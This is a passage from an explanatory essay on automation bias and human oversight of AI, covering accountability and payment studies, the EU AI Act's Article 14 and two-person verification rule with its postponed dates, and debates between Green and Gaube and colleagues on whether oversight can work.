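If people check less because they feel the system is responsible, an employer might get them to check more by holding them accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions while they worked with a computer aid. These students showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. The same approach had no significant effect on airline pilots.

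What people are held accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are held accountable. If an employer reprimands the supervisor for every warning she dismisses, she will respond by evacuating. Holding her accountable for reading the gauge would instead reward checking, whatever she decided afterwards. She could still enter a reading without looking, much as doctors in Alabama picked meaningless reasons for their overrides, but comparing her entries with the gauge's own record would reveal this.

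Paying people for accuracy has a limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which people answered questions with access to a model that was usually wrong about them. The researchers chose a weak model so that nobody could defend relying on it as sensible delegation. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the AI, 9% with it, and 16% with it when they were paid for accuracy.

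Payment therefore recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy. It had less effect on how often people admitted they didn't know, which was 44% without the AI, 3% with it, and 8% with both the AI and payment. Payment may have made people try harder without making them doubt an answer they already had. A supervisor who has only the detector's message could likewise fail to doubt it, however much she cares about being right.

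### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and several uses by police. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

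Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. Vicente and Matute's general warning was close to a minimal version of this requirement, and in their third experiment it barely changed what people did while the AI was on. Awareness may be necessary, but an organisation that only tells its staff about automation bias has little reason to expect them to catch the AI's mistakes.

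The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments are especially likely to want such systems in those fields.

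A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16%. If they look at the same blurred image and the same confidence score, they could both accept close to 40%. Skitka's pairs, who shared one screen, did no better than individuals. The word "separately" in the Act therefore matters, and a stronger requirement would give the second reviewer different evidence or hide the AI's score.

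The two-person rule doesn't cover most warnings people receive at work. The Act's high-risk list includes software that police use to estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. That could include VioGén if it counts as an AI system, but one officer could still accept its rating alone.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

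Providers could use the extra time to find out what works, because the Act imposes detailed obligations but offers limited practical guidance (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the requirements into questions for developers. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch.

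### Whether people can do what the law asks

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to the whole approach of relying on people to check algorithms. He examined 41 oversight policies and argued that they require people to judge an algorithm's advice and override it when it is wrong, which research shows people can't do reliably. He also argued that such policies do harm, because an official's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame for its failures from the agency that chose it to the official.

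Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this. They cite Green on cases where oversight may not be humanly possible, and they warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think oversight can be designed and evaluated. An organisation has to appoint particular people, train them and give them time, and it should judge their oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

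One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while another looks for patterns over weeks and can have the system changed. In a warehouse, for example, an engineer could review a year of a detector's warnings, notice that most of the false ones followed floor cleaning, and move the sensor. The engineer would never have to dismiss a live warning in the middle of the night.

Working conditions can make oversight fail even when the people checking are experts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These approaches use the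 limited time better but will miss mistakes that nobody expects.

The trials suggest that many people can judge the case themselves, though Green is right about how they often behave once they have seen advice. On the cases that the AI got wrong, both Buçinca's participants and Vicente and Matute's did far better without it. The advice stopped many of them from using what they could see.

Design can recover some of that ability, as the forcing trial shows. It can do much less for someone who has no independent evidence, such as a programmer who sees only a script's name, or a Spanish police officer whose only source is the interview that produced the score. These people would need other evidence before their oversight could improve.

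An organisation can test its own oversight by planting wrong warnings and counting how many of them people catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. It would need to plant about 100 to estimate a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points. A hospital with thousands of alerts a week could do this. A warehouse whose detector gives one warning a year would have to use drills, because planting 100 false warnings in ordinary work would teach the supervisor to ignore the detector.

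Green also wants evidence of this kind, and proposes that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He still disagrees with Gaube and colleagues about what to do when the test fails or nobody has run it. His proposal would keep the system out of use until the agency could justify it, whereas they leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible.
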